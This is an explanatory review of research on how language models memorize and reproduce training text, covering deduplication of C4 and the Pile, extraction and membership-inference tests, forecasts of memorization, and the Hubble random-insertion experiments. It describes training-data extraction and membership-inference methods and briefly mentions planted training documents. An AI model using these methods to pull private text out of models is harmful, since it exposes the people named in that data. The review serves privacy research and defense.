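Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages. After each of the two passes through the training data, they had every model generate 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt, picking each token at random from the 50 most probable. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data.

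| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one training pass, deduplication had reduced copying by a factor of 10 or 14, depending on the method, and after two passes by a factor of 6 or 9. The team trained only one large model on each version of the corpus, so the differences between the two methods could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between either method and the original corpus.

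Most of the copied text was advertising. Lee and colleagues print examples ranging from a sales pitch that appears 5,497 times in C4 to a power-washing advertisement that appears only once. The power-washing advertisement names a town in Illinois, so it may come from a template with near-copies for other towns.

The researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of C4 documents. When the prompt came from a training document with duplicates, the model trained on the original corpus reproduced the true continuation, or something very close to it, more than 40% of the time. The next table uses a stricter measure, the count of exact 50-token runs, for the text the models wrote after one pass.

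| Source of the prompt | Original C4 | Near-duplicate documents removed | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Held-out document with a near-copy in the training data | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Held-out document without one | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

The original model copied 85 times as much after a prompt from a duplicated document as after one from a unique document. For unique training documents, its copying rate was only slightly above the 0.25% for unrelated documents outside its training data, so it had memorized very little of the text that occurred once. Removing near-duplicate documents did not change that amount. Almost all of the reduction in copying therefore came from the duplicated text, which is strong evidence that the duplicates caused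 the copying.

Deduplication didn't remove the whole effect. The two models trained on deduplicated data still copied 8 and 26 times as much after prompts from duplicated documents as after prompts from unique ones. Lee and colleagues concluded that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

### The effect on perplexity

Removing text from a corpus could have made the models worse at predicting language in general, so Lee and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text. They also trained nine smaller models, three on each version of C4, to see how much the results varied by chance. The smaller models all had similar perplexity on held-out C4 documents without duplicates. On held-out documents with near-copies in the original training data, the models trained on deduplicated data did worse, as expected, because the model trained on the original data had already seen nearly the same text.

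The same overlap can make other models look better than they are. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.11 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.58 on the rest. The 61-word wedding passage occurs 61 times in C4's held-out set, so a model that had memorized it would score better there without being better at predicting new text.

Removing repeated passages from the training data lowered the large model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, although the model had trained on fewer distinct tokens. The smaller models varied by about 1 point. This suggests a real improvement, but the evidence comes from only one large model per corpus.

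Repeats can do more damage than they did in the C4 models. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters and reserved 10% of the training tokens for repeated documents. They varied only how they divided those tokens, from a large set of documents repeated a few times to a tiny set repeated thousands of times. The damage was greatest between these extremes. The largest model did worst at about 155 repeats, when it only matched a model trained without repeats on two-thirds of the computing power. Duplicate counts in C4 range from two to tens of thousands, so only some of its repeats would fall in the most harmful range. That may be why removing them had a modest effect on perplexity.

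### Ten copies and a thousandfold difference

Lee and colleagues compared documents with and without duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how copying changed with the number of duplicates. They generated text from several models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, including two of the C4 models, and counted how often each 100-character passage from the training data appeared in it. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a passage that occurred once.

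The models reproduced passages with ten copies in the training data more than ten times as often as passages with one copy. Even so, in an output as long as the training corpus, every passage would appear less often than it had in training, and passages with one copy would hardly appear at all.

This need not conflict with the finding of Chang and colleagues that ten copies have less than ten times the effect of one, because they measured log probabilities, while Kandpal and colleagues counted whole passages. Modest gains in the probability of each token multiply over the length of a passage. If a 100-character passage is 25 tokens long and extra copies raise the probability of each token by 32%, the model becomes 1.32²⁵, or about 1,000, times as likely to produce the whole passage.

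The factor of 1,000 doesn't isolate the effect of the copies, because text that occurs ten times on the web differs in other ways from text that occurs once, and some of it is easier to predict. Carlini and colleagues found an example in T5, a family of models that trained on C4 by filling in missing tokens. T5 could complete at least 6.2% of passages with 138 to 158 copies, but less than 5.1% of passages with 159 to 196. Most of the passages in the first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

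Kandpal and colleagues also tested deduplication by comparing two of Lee and colleagues' models, one trained on the original C4 and the other on C4 without repeated passages. They generated a million texts from each and searched them for 400-character passages from the training data. The first model produced 1,427,212 different passages and the second produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

Finally, Kandpal and colleagues tested membership inference, which an attacker can use to work out which parts of a model's output are real training data. They tried three simple measures, one based on how well a text compresses, on the output of a model with 345 million parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the best measure scored 0.90 for passages with many copies, but all three scored close to 0.5 for passages with a single copy.

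Some single-copy passages can be detected, even though detection is close to chance on average. When the researchers set the best measure to flag only 0.1% of the texts that weren't in the training data, it flagged about 10% of the single-copy passages, 100 times the rate of random guessing. The model trained on deduplicated C4 rarely reproduced training data, but the best measure identified the passages it did reproduce almost as well as those from the model trained with duplicates, scoring 0.87 against 0.88. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few passages from the deduplicated model were unusual in some way that made them easy to identify.

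### The retest by Carlini and colleagues

Carlini and colleagues asked whether passages with many copies in the original C4 were still easier to extract from the models trained on the deduplicated versions. They ran their 50-token extraction test on all three of Lee and colleagues' models, using passages from C4 grouped by how many copies each had in the original corpus.

The model trained without repeated passages completed 1.2% of passages with fewer than 35 copies, compared with 3.6% for the original model. Deduplication still helped for passages with up to about 100 copies, but made no difference above that. Passages with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those with fewer.

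This is surprising, because the deduplication software should have removed nearly all of those copies. Carlini and colleagues suggest that it missed some duplicates, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text is imperfect and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate. For example, the search for repeated passages only catches texts that share a run of 50 tokens, so it keeps both versions of a text in full if they differ by one word in every 40 tokens. A passage with hundreds of exact copies probably also has many slightly altered versions (fuzzy duplicates), which add to memorization too. Carlini and colleagues didn't check how many altered versions remained in the cleaned C4, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

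The result matters because developers would most expect deduplication to deal with the most repeated passages. It also means that a large overall fall in copying in unprompted text doesn't guarantee that a particular well-known passage has become hard to extract.

### Why the reductions differ

The three teams tested the same models but measured different things. This table shows the original model and the model trained without repeated passages.

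| Test | What the researchers counted | Original C4 | Repeated passages removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, no prompt | Share of generated tokens in copied runs of 50 tokens | 1.926% | 0.138% | 14 times |
| Kandpal and colleagues, no prompt | Different 400-character training passages in a million texts | 1,427,212 | 68,090 | 21 times |
| Carlini and colleagues, prompt from C4 | Share of passages with fewer than 35 copies that the model completes | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3 times |

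(Lee and colleagues' headline figure of 10 times is a round number that covers both of their methods.)

Prompts account for much of the difference. Without a prompt, a model has to generate the start of a memorized passage itself, and it does so far more often for passages with many copies. Those passages therefore make up a large part of the copied text, so removing their duplicates has a large effect. With a prompt, the researcher supplies the start, so the model can reproduce even a passage it would almost never begin unaided. Carlini and colleagues' factor of 3 also excludes passages with 35 or more copies and gives rarer ones much more weight than they have in unprompted output.

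Lee and colleagues' results with prompts vary even more. Training without repeated passages reduced copying by a factor of 48 when the prompts came from held-out documents with near-copies in the original training data, by a factor of 6 when they came from duplicated training documents, and by a factor of only 2 when they came from unique training documents.

The difference between 14 and 21 is harder to explain. Kandpal and colleagues required longer matches, and a model that has memorized a text less well is more likely to make a mistake before reaching 400 characters. The teams also generated texts of different lengths and counted repeated output differently, so there is little reason to expect the same number.

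The larger reductions are a better guide to what a model will produce when nobody is trying to extract specific text. The retest, in which deduplication gave much less protection, is closer to the case of someone who already has the first half of a document and wants the rest.

### What the researchers left open

Lee and colleagues counted every match with the training data as a problem, whether it was a phone number, a common phrase or a famous quotation. They noticed that much of what the models copied was harmless, but they didn't measure how much. They also didn't look for tasks on which deduplication might make a model worse. Some tasks require memorization, such as answering factual questions without access to documents.

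Deduplication can't protect a secret that occurs only once. Lee and colleagues argue that bank passwords and medical records, for example, should never be in training data. Deduplication is still needed with formal privacy methods such as differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect the model. That limit applies to each copy separately, so Kandpal and colleagues point out that many copies together can still have a large effect.

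Lee and colleagues also warn that removing repeated passages can separate a text from its author's name. A credit often appears on many pages while the work it refers to appears on only one, so the software deletes the credit as a duplicate and keeps the work. In C4, they found five copies of a short biography of a self-help author and 48 copies of a notice that a site's images may not be reused without the owner's permission. A model trained on the cleaned corpus could learn what such pages contain without learning whose work it is.

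## The Pile: how well the number of copies predicts what a model repeats

Removing duplicates from C4 showed that copies matter, but not how many a passage needs before a model will repeat it. An early hint came from GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI trained on web pages linked from Reddit. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) found that one of those pages, on the text-sharing site Pastebin, repeated some Reddit links many times. The researchers gave three GPT-2 models the opening that these links share, generated 10,000 continuations from each model and checked which links appeared in full.

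The researchers list 13 of the links. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced all ten that occurred 33 times or more and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest, with about 120 million parameters, produced none. The middle-sized model produced four, including links with 64 and 56 copies but not those with 76 and 72. When the researchers supplied six more characters of each link and used a more thorough search, the middle-sized model produced four more links, and the smallest produced only the one with 359 copies.

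Thirteen links from one page are a small sample, and the team chose the page because GPT-2 had already memorized part of it. GPT-2 made about 12 passes through its training data, so text that appeared 33 times in the data came up almost 400 times during training. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents beforehand, but not repetition within a single document.

### Sampling passages by duplicate count

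Two years later, Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of copies on a much larger scale in the work that established the 50-token extraction test. They used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI had trained these models on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, computer code and other text.

A random sample of the Pile would contain hardly any passages with hundreds of copies. The researchers therefore used a suffix array to group passages into narrow ranges by number of copies, such as 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each range. They repeated this for passages of different lengths, up to 500 tokens, and collected about 500,000 in total. They used all but the last 50 tokens of each passage as the prompt.

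Across passages with 2 to 900 copies, the extractable share rose log-linearly:

extractable share ≈ a + b × log(number of copies)

Here a and b are constants, so going from 5 copies to 50 adds about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. The models did complete some passages with only a few copies, though rarely, so even a few leftover duplicates carry some risk.

Model size had a similar effect. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the extractable share, or about 6 points per doubling. The share also rose roughly log-linearly with prompt length, from 33% to 65%. To check whether longer passages were simply easier to memorize, the researchers compared prompts of equal length from passages of different lengths. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that the longer prompts caused the increase.

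A larger model might complete more passages just because it is better at guessing. To test this, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. The largest GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models completed hardly more than smaller ones. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Guessing therefore explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's score.

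These percentages come from a sample that the researchers deliberately filled with repeated text. In a uniform random sample of 1,000-token passages, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7%, compared with 4% for the smallest GPT-Neo and 2% for the largest GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues estimate from such samples that at least 1% of the Pile can be extracted from the largest model but not from GPT-2.

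### Why the two curves differ

The log-linear curve is much less steep than the one Kandpal and colleagues found for web text, where ten copies made a model about 1,000 times as likely to generate a passage. The two results are not directly comparable, because Carlini and colleagues counted the share of passages that a model completes when prompted, while Kandpal and colleagues counted how often each passage appears when the model writes freely.

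A prompted test with greedy decoding has a yes-or-no result. Suppose a model gives every correct token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.87. No other token can be more probable, so greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly. Random sampling would produce it only about once in 1,000 tries (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). If further copies raise each probability to 0.999, random sampling produces the suffix 95% of the time, about 1,000 times as often as before, but the result of the prompted test stays the same.

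A passage passes the prompted test once it has enough copies to make every correct token the model's top choice. That number varies from passage to passage. If as many passages need 10 to 100 copies as need 100 to 1,000, the share of extractable passages rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in copies, which makes the curve log-linear. This can happen even if the probability the model gives each passage rises very steeply with the number of copies.

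The prompt accounts for the rest of the difference, because a model that writes without one must also produce the beginning of the passage. If ten copies made the beginning 30 times as likely and the remainder 30 times as likely, the whole passage would become 900 times as likely. A prompted test would measure only the 30-fold increase for the remainder, because the prompt supplies the beginning.

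### Where duplicate counts mislead

Even the 6-billion-parameter model failed to reproduce some passages exactly, though the Pile contained thousands of copies of them. Carlini and colleagues found that the model completed many of these almost correctly, missing only characters that didn't affect the meaning. The model also reproduced some passages with few copies, mostly ones that were easy to continue.

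A larger model can fail the extraction test by correcting an error in the original text. One conference notice in the Pile breaks off mid-word, at "United Kingdo", and then starts again. The smallest GPT-Neo model reproduced the broken word, but the two largest wrote "Kingdom", so the notice didn't count as extractable from them.

Whether a model repeats a passage also depends partly on how often the same opening continues differently elsewhere. Suppose 100 pages say that the Harbour Road ferry runs every day except Sunday, and 300 pages with an older timetable say every day except Monday. Given the shared opening, a model will probably write "Monday", and the Sunday version will fail the test despite its 100 copies. This seems to be common. In a separate check of passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared after the same prompt somewhere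 in the Pile.

The number of copies was a much weaker predictor of what T5 repeated, as its results on passages of blank space showed. T5, which learned by filling in missing tokens, also memorized far less overall. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters correctly filled in every missing token in 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of such passages, given a 150-token prompt. One likely reason is that T5 is trained to predict only 15% of a passage's tokens each time it processes a copy, whereas GPT-Neo is trained to predict all of them. The corpora and tests also differed, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

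Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models whose training data overlapped with the Pile. Its makers had removed duplicates, dropped parts of the Pile and added new sources. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of the Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo, which is about 500 times smaller. Deduplication or the other changes to the data may explain this, but the researchers couldn't separate the two without access to OPT's corpus. The duplicate counts also came from the Pile rather than from OPT's training data.

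### Differences between model families

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families, each on its own training data. It prompted each model with 32 tokens and checked whether the model reproduced the next 32. Within each family, the share of memorized passages rose roughly log-linearly with model size, as it had for GPT-Neo.

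The share differed by a factor of up to 100 between model families. StarCoder, which trained only on computer code, completed almost 10% of its passages, and the first generation of OLMo completed the fewest. OLMo 3, though more capable, completed a smaller share than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OLMo 3's larger corpus.

The type of text accounts for some of these differences. Code and other highly structured text made up about three-quarters of what the Pythia models memorized. Larger models memorized more ordinary prose. In the first OLMo family, for example, prose grew from 10.6% of the memorized passages at 1 billion parameters to 15.7% at 7 billion. However, the researchers classified text by its source, and one source for OLMo 2 mixed several kinds of text.

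Chen and colleagues also found that memorized passages tended to contain more common tokens. Token frequency differs from duplicate count, since a passage of common tokens may occur only once, so this finding doesn't show whether copies have the same effect in every model family. Their work does show that a model's absolute extraction rate can't be estimated from its size and another family's results.

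### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

If the count alone can mislead, a predictor should combine it with other information. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, built one for Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using the versions trained on a deduplicated Pile. They divided memorized text into three categories:

- **Recitation** is the memorization of a passage with more than five copies, such as a software licence or a well-known Bible verse.
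- **Reconstruction** is the completion of a predictable pattern, such as the numbers from 181 to 202. A model can do this without having stored the passage.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, which means rare text with no simple pattern.

The boundary at five copies was based on the data. Among rare passages, memorized text had much lower perplexity than other text. This difference was largest at six copies and nearly disappeared for passages with many copies. Moving the boundary to one or ten copies generally did not improve predictions.

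| Category | Memorized passages, 70-million-parameter model | Memorized passages, 12-billion-parameter model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

Most memorized passages had many copies, but rare ones grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% of the total to 13.3%. (The paper prints 11.34% for the larger model and describes a sudden late rise in reconstruction during its training, but neither agrees with the paper's own counts.)

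Many of the recollected passages were legal or religious texts, which exist in many slightly different versions. Rare passages with more close matches in the Pile were no more likely to be memorized, however, and were sometimes less likely. This may be because each variant makes it harder for the model to reproduce one exact version.

The predictor is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability:

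P(memorized) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature of the passage, such as its duplicate count, its perplexity, how well it compresses or how rare its tokens are. Each w is a weight the regression learns. Prashanth and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each category. Together, these predicted memorization better than a single regression for all text or three regressions for categories that a computer search chose. The exception was rare text, where many passages flagged as memorized had not been.

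A higher duplicate count predicted a higher likelihood of memorization in the regression for rare text, but the count had almost no weight in the regression for text with more than five copies. Prashanth and colleagues conclude that exposure beyond five copies hardly increases memorization. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-Neo results, where the extractable share kept rising up to 900 copies.

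The regression probably understates the effect of copies because it also includes perplexity, which falls when a model trains on more copies of a passage. Perplexity therefore already provides much of the information in the count. Logistic regression also assumes that each additional unit of a feature has the same effect on the log-odds, which may be a poor fit if the tenth copy matters more than the thousandth. The low weight is good evidence that the count adds little to a prediction that already uses perplexity, but weak evidence that further copies have little effect.

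### Forecasts from smaller models and earlier checkpoints

A developer can measure perplexity only after training a model. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether cheaper training runs could predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter Pythia would memorize. All the Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI saved many checkpoints (copies of a model partway through training).

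The researchers tried two ways of forecasting which passages the large model would memorize. They assumed it would memorize either the same passages as a smaller, finished model or the passages it had already memorized at an earlier checkpoint. Precision is the share of forecast passages that the final model memorized. Recall is the share of the final model's memorized passages that the forecast included. The table's estimates of the computing power needed for each forecast are proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

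| Basis of the forecast | Share of the full training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished model, 1.4 billion | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

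(The checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences of the training data, because the earliest checkpoint had trained on no others. They correct an earlier draft in which a programming error had made recall look substantially higher.)

Precision was high throughout, so a large model will very probably memorize a passage that a small one memorizes. GPT-Neo had the same pattern. In one test, the largest model completed all but 293 of the 4,812 passages that the smallest completed.

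A developer who wants to keep a medical record out of a model's output needs a forecast with high recall, meaning one that catches nearly everything the model will memorize. If a forecast based on a smaller model misses the record, the developer may pay for a full training run and get a model that can reproduce it. Even the 1.4-billion-parameter model missed 45% of what the 12-billion-parameter model memorized. Biderman and colleagues advise against treating a smaller model's results as a guarantee.

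They also suggest training on sensitive passages early, so that a partly trained checkpoint can be used to check whether the model is memorizing them. This relies on an earlier finding that a passage's position in the Pythia training data didn't affect whether the model memorized it. However, for budgets above about a tenth of the full model's training compute, fully trained smaller models identified more of the passages the full model memorized than checkpoints using the same compute.

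### Why common passages need their copies

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined what happens to memorized passages over the course of Pythia's training. They split the change in a passage's loss at each step into the contributions of different parts of the update, including the passage itself and the other training text. Each contribution is a product of three quantities:

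change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity measures how much the loss on the passage changes when the model's parameters change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the passage's loss fastest. It is positive if the update helps the model predict the passage, negative if the update makes the prediction worse, and zero if it has no effect.

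The researchers studied 32 memorized and 32 unmemorized passages with more than five copies, and the same number of each with up to five. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average alignment of a passage with its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for memorized passages with up to five, and about 0.18 for unmemorized passages. Each encounter with a memorized passage therefore pushed the model more directly towards reproducing it than an encounter with an unmemorized one did.

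Updates from other text had little effect on the memorized rare passages but worked against the memorized common ones from step 256 until the end of training. Eichin and colleagues conclude that training keeps overwriting the common passages, so the model needs further copies to restore them. The rare passages seem to depend on parameter changes that updates from other text don't undo.

This would explain why some text survives with a few copies while other text needs many. It also fits the passages that had many copies but weren't memorized. Other text didn't overwrite them, but their own updates were no better aligned than those of rare unmemorized text, so repetition alone wasn't enough. The evidence is indirect because the team inserted the passages into simulated training steps, which started from saved checkpoints and left out part of the method that Pythia's training had used to compute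 updates.

The same measurements helped predict memorization early in training. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through, a simple classifier that combined them with the passage's loss could tell memorized from unmemorized passages with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% using loss alone. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%.

This is a smaller advance on the 2023 Pythia forecasts than it sounds. Half of the 128 test passages were memorized, but memorized text is rare in a real corpus. If 1% of passages were memorized, a classifier that labeled 90% of each kind correctly would flag 11 unmemorized passages for every memorized one. Eichin and colleagues also could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that Biderman and colleagues had listed as memorized, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

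### Forecasts before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, often private collection of text. A developer can measure the model's response to that text beforehand, which makes memorization easier to predict than in pretraining. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on a million passages from each of six sources. They excluded passages that a model could already complete, then trained a classifier to predict which of the rest it would memorize.

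The classifier learned from the results of one fine-tuning run. Its inputs were how well each passage compresses, the original model's loss on the passage, and how much that loss falls after a single training step on it. In one set of tests, the researchers also included the number of exact and near copies. The table gives the results for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. As in the membership inference tests, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

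| Source | Compressibility and copies | Loss | Response to training | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.676 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.888 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.912 | 0.963 | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| The Stack (code) | 0.855 | 0.935 | 0.953 | 0.977 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 0.960 | 0.791 | 0.765 | 0.972 |
| Enron (emails) | 0.880 | 0.956 | 0.970 | 0.985 |

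The number of copies and compressibility were the best predictors only for WildChat, which contains a lot of repeated and templated text. For web pages, they were much weaker predictors than the model's own response. A duplicate count is therefore more useful for collections where more of the memorization comes from copies.

The count of whole copies also misses repetition inside otherwise different passages. Borkar and colleagues compared memorized and unmemorized passages that started with a similar loss and responded similarly to a training step. They counted how often the eight-token runs in each suffix occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among the mathematical passages whose loss fell fastest, the median count was about 4,700 for memorized passages and 35 for the others. The Enron emails were an exception for Pythia, probably because so many share headers and disclaimers, but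 with 32-token runs the memorized emails had more overlap too.

The method transferred across model sizes better than the Pythia forecasts had. A classifier trained on the results of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted what a 14-billion-parameter one would memorize, scoring 0.965 on FineWeb, 0.909 on The Stack and 0.734 on WildChat. Biderman and colleagues had used the small model's list of memorized passages as the forecast, so it missed anything that only the large model memorized. Borkar and colleagues used the small model to learn what memorized passages have in common, then looked for those features in the large model's response.

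Memorization during fine-tuning also grew with model size, but a power law fit the growth better than a log-linear curve. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the memorized share by about 2.7 on The Stack, 2.5 on WildChat and 6.8 on FineWeb. These estimates are based on only five model sizes.

A developer could use the classifier to decide which passages to inspect. For Pythia, the riskiest 1% of a new FineWeb sample contained 94.6% of the passages that the model went on to memorize, although over 99% of the flagged passages were false alarms. For WildChat, the riskiest 1% contained only 7.2% of the memorized passages. About 4% of all WildChat passages were memorized, so even a perfect ranking could have placed only about a quarter of the memorized ones in the top 1%.

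When the researchers removed the riskiest 10% and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model again, the memorized share fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on The Stack, from 4.87% to 2.90% on WildChat and from 0.039% to zero on FineWeb. Removing a random 10% made little difference. Accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The method removes flagged passages altogether, whereas deduplication normally keeps one copy. It therefore suits only text the developer can do without.

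## The Hubble models: copies inserted at random in known numbers

People copy licences because the exact wording matters, verses because they are famous, and templates because they are easy to fill in, so the copied texts are not a random sample. Much of this text is also predictable, and a model may complete it for that reason rather than because of the copies. Famous passages also appear in partial quotations and commentary, which a count of exact copies misses. Training models on C4 with and without its duplicates showed that duplicates cause models to copy more text overall, but it did not show how a given number of copies affects a given passage.

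Factors other than the number of copies can have a large effect on memorization. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated Liu and colleagues' deletion test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which also completed a significant share of 1,000 passages whose duplicate count was now zero. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) kept the number of copies the same and varied the text. They continued training partly trained Pythia models, inserting passages published after the Pile was collected and scrambled versions of those passages. The models usually memorized longer stretches of the originals than of the scrambled versions.

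In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with this kind of problem by choosing at random how many copies of each passage to insert into the training data, much as medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random.

### Random assignment

The Hubble team collected passages from public-domain books and recent Wikipedia articles, along with biographies of invented people, chat logs and questions from standard tests. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller collections used only some of these numbers, and mixed the copies into web text from Common Crawl. Because the assignment was random, texts with 256 copies should be no simpler or more famous on average than texts with none. If a model memorizes them better, the copies are the cause. The texts with no copies also show how well a model can predict similar text it has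 never trained on.

The web text could already have contained copies of the chosen passages, so the team searched for them and removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. For passages longer than 40 tokens, they looked for shared sequences of tokens about half as long as the passage, so some altered copies may remain. These shouldn't bias the comparison, because random assignment spreads them across the groups.

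The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without the inserted texts. Counting every copy, the insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and did not reduce the models' general abilities. Wei and colleagues also trained three smaller models, each with only one group of inserted texts, relating to copyright, privacy or tests. These behaved like the model trained with all three groups, so the groups had little effect on one another.

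Random assignment failed for one test, ELLie, which consists of questions about sentences with missing words. Many of the questions share the same first sentence, and some of these were randomly assigned to the group with no copies while others went to groups with many. Models trained with the insertions answered more than half of the supposedly unseen questions correctly, while models trained without them answered almost none. The team therefore decided against using ELLie to measure the effect of copies. The same problem could occur in any experiment that treats near-duplicates as separate texts.

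### Sixteen copies in two corpora

Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is one copy per 6.25 billion tokens, while the same 16 copies in 500 billion tokens is one per 31.25 billion. Training took 48,000 steps on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger, so the model trained on a copy about every 3,000 steps with the smaller corpus and every 14,900 with the larger. The larger corpus would need 80 copies to match the relative frequency in the smaller one.

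For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts less well on nearly all the tests when it trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend using it alongside deduplication. They conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their results support the direction of this effect, but with only two corpus sizes, they can't show that 80 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as 16 in the smaller one.

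Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues had already measured dilution in smaller models in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They took questions from seven standard tests and compared accuracy on those inserted into the training data with accuracy on similar ones left out. For a model with 124 million parameters trained on about 5 billion tokens, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. When the model trained on about 37 billion tokens, 12 copies made no detectable difference.

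The main reason is forgetting. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted up to 144 copies of each question during a short period early in training. After the model had trained on about 12 billion tokens of other text, its advantage on those questions was gone. They also inserted test questions into OLMo 7B's training data four times each, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the model had lost 87% of that gain.

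Dilution may not help against documents planted to teach a model a behaviour, because a near-constant number of them can be enough however large the corpus is.

### Larger models need fewer copies

The 8-billion-parameter Hubble models needed fewer copies of a text to memorize it than the 1-billion-parameter models did. The table illustrates the difference with membership inference scores from a test based on loss alone, where a score of 0.5 again means guessing. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

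| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For book passages, the larger model scored the same with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64, and the scores for biographies were also close. At these counts, eight times as many parameters had about the same effect as four times as many copies. A developer who trains a larger model on a larger corpus may therefore lose some or all of the benefit of dilution.

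Among three models with about the same number of parameters, those with more layers also memorized slightly more.

### Early copies fade

To test how the timing of copies affects memorization, the Hubble team trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting all the copies in a single half or quarter of the run. The model given the copies only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The model given them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model given the same copies throughout the run. Saved checkpoints explain the difference, because they show that memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked when they stopped, and then declined.

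Late copies may also have more effect because a model that is better at predicting language in general has less left to learn about any particular passage. In their work on Pythia, Huang and colleagues inserted the same passages at three stages of training, and the later versions of each model memorized longer stretches.

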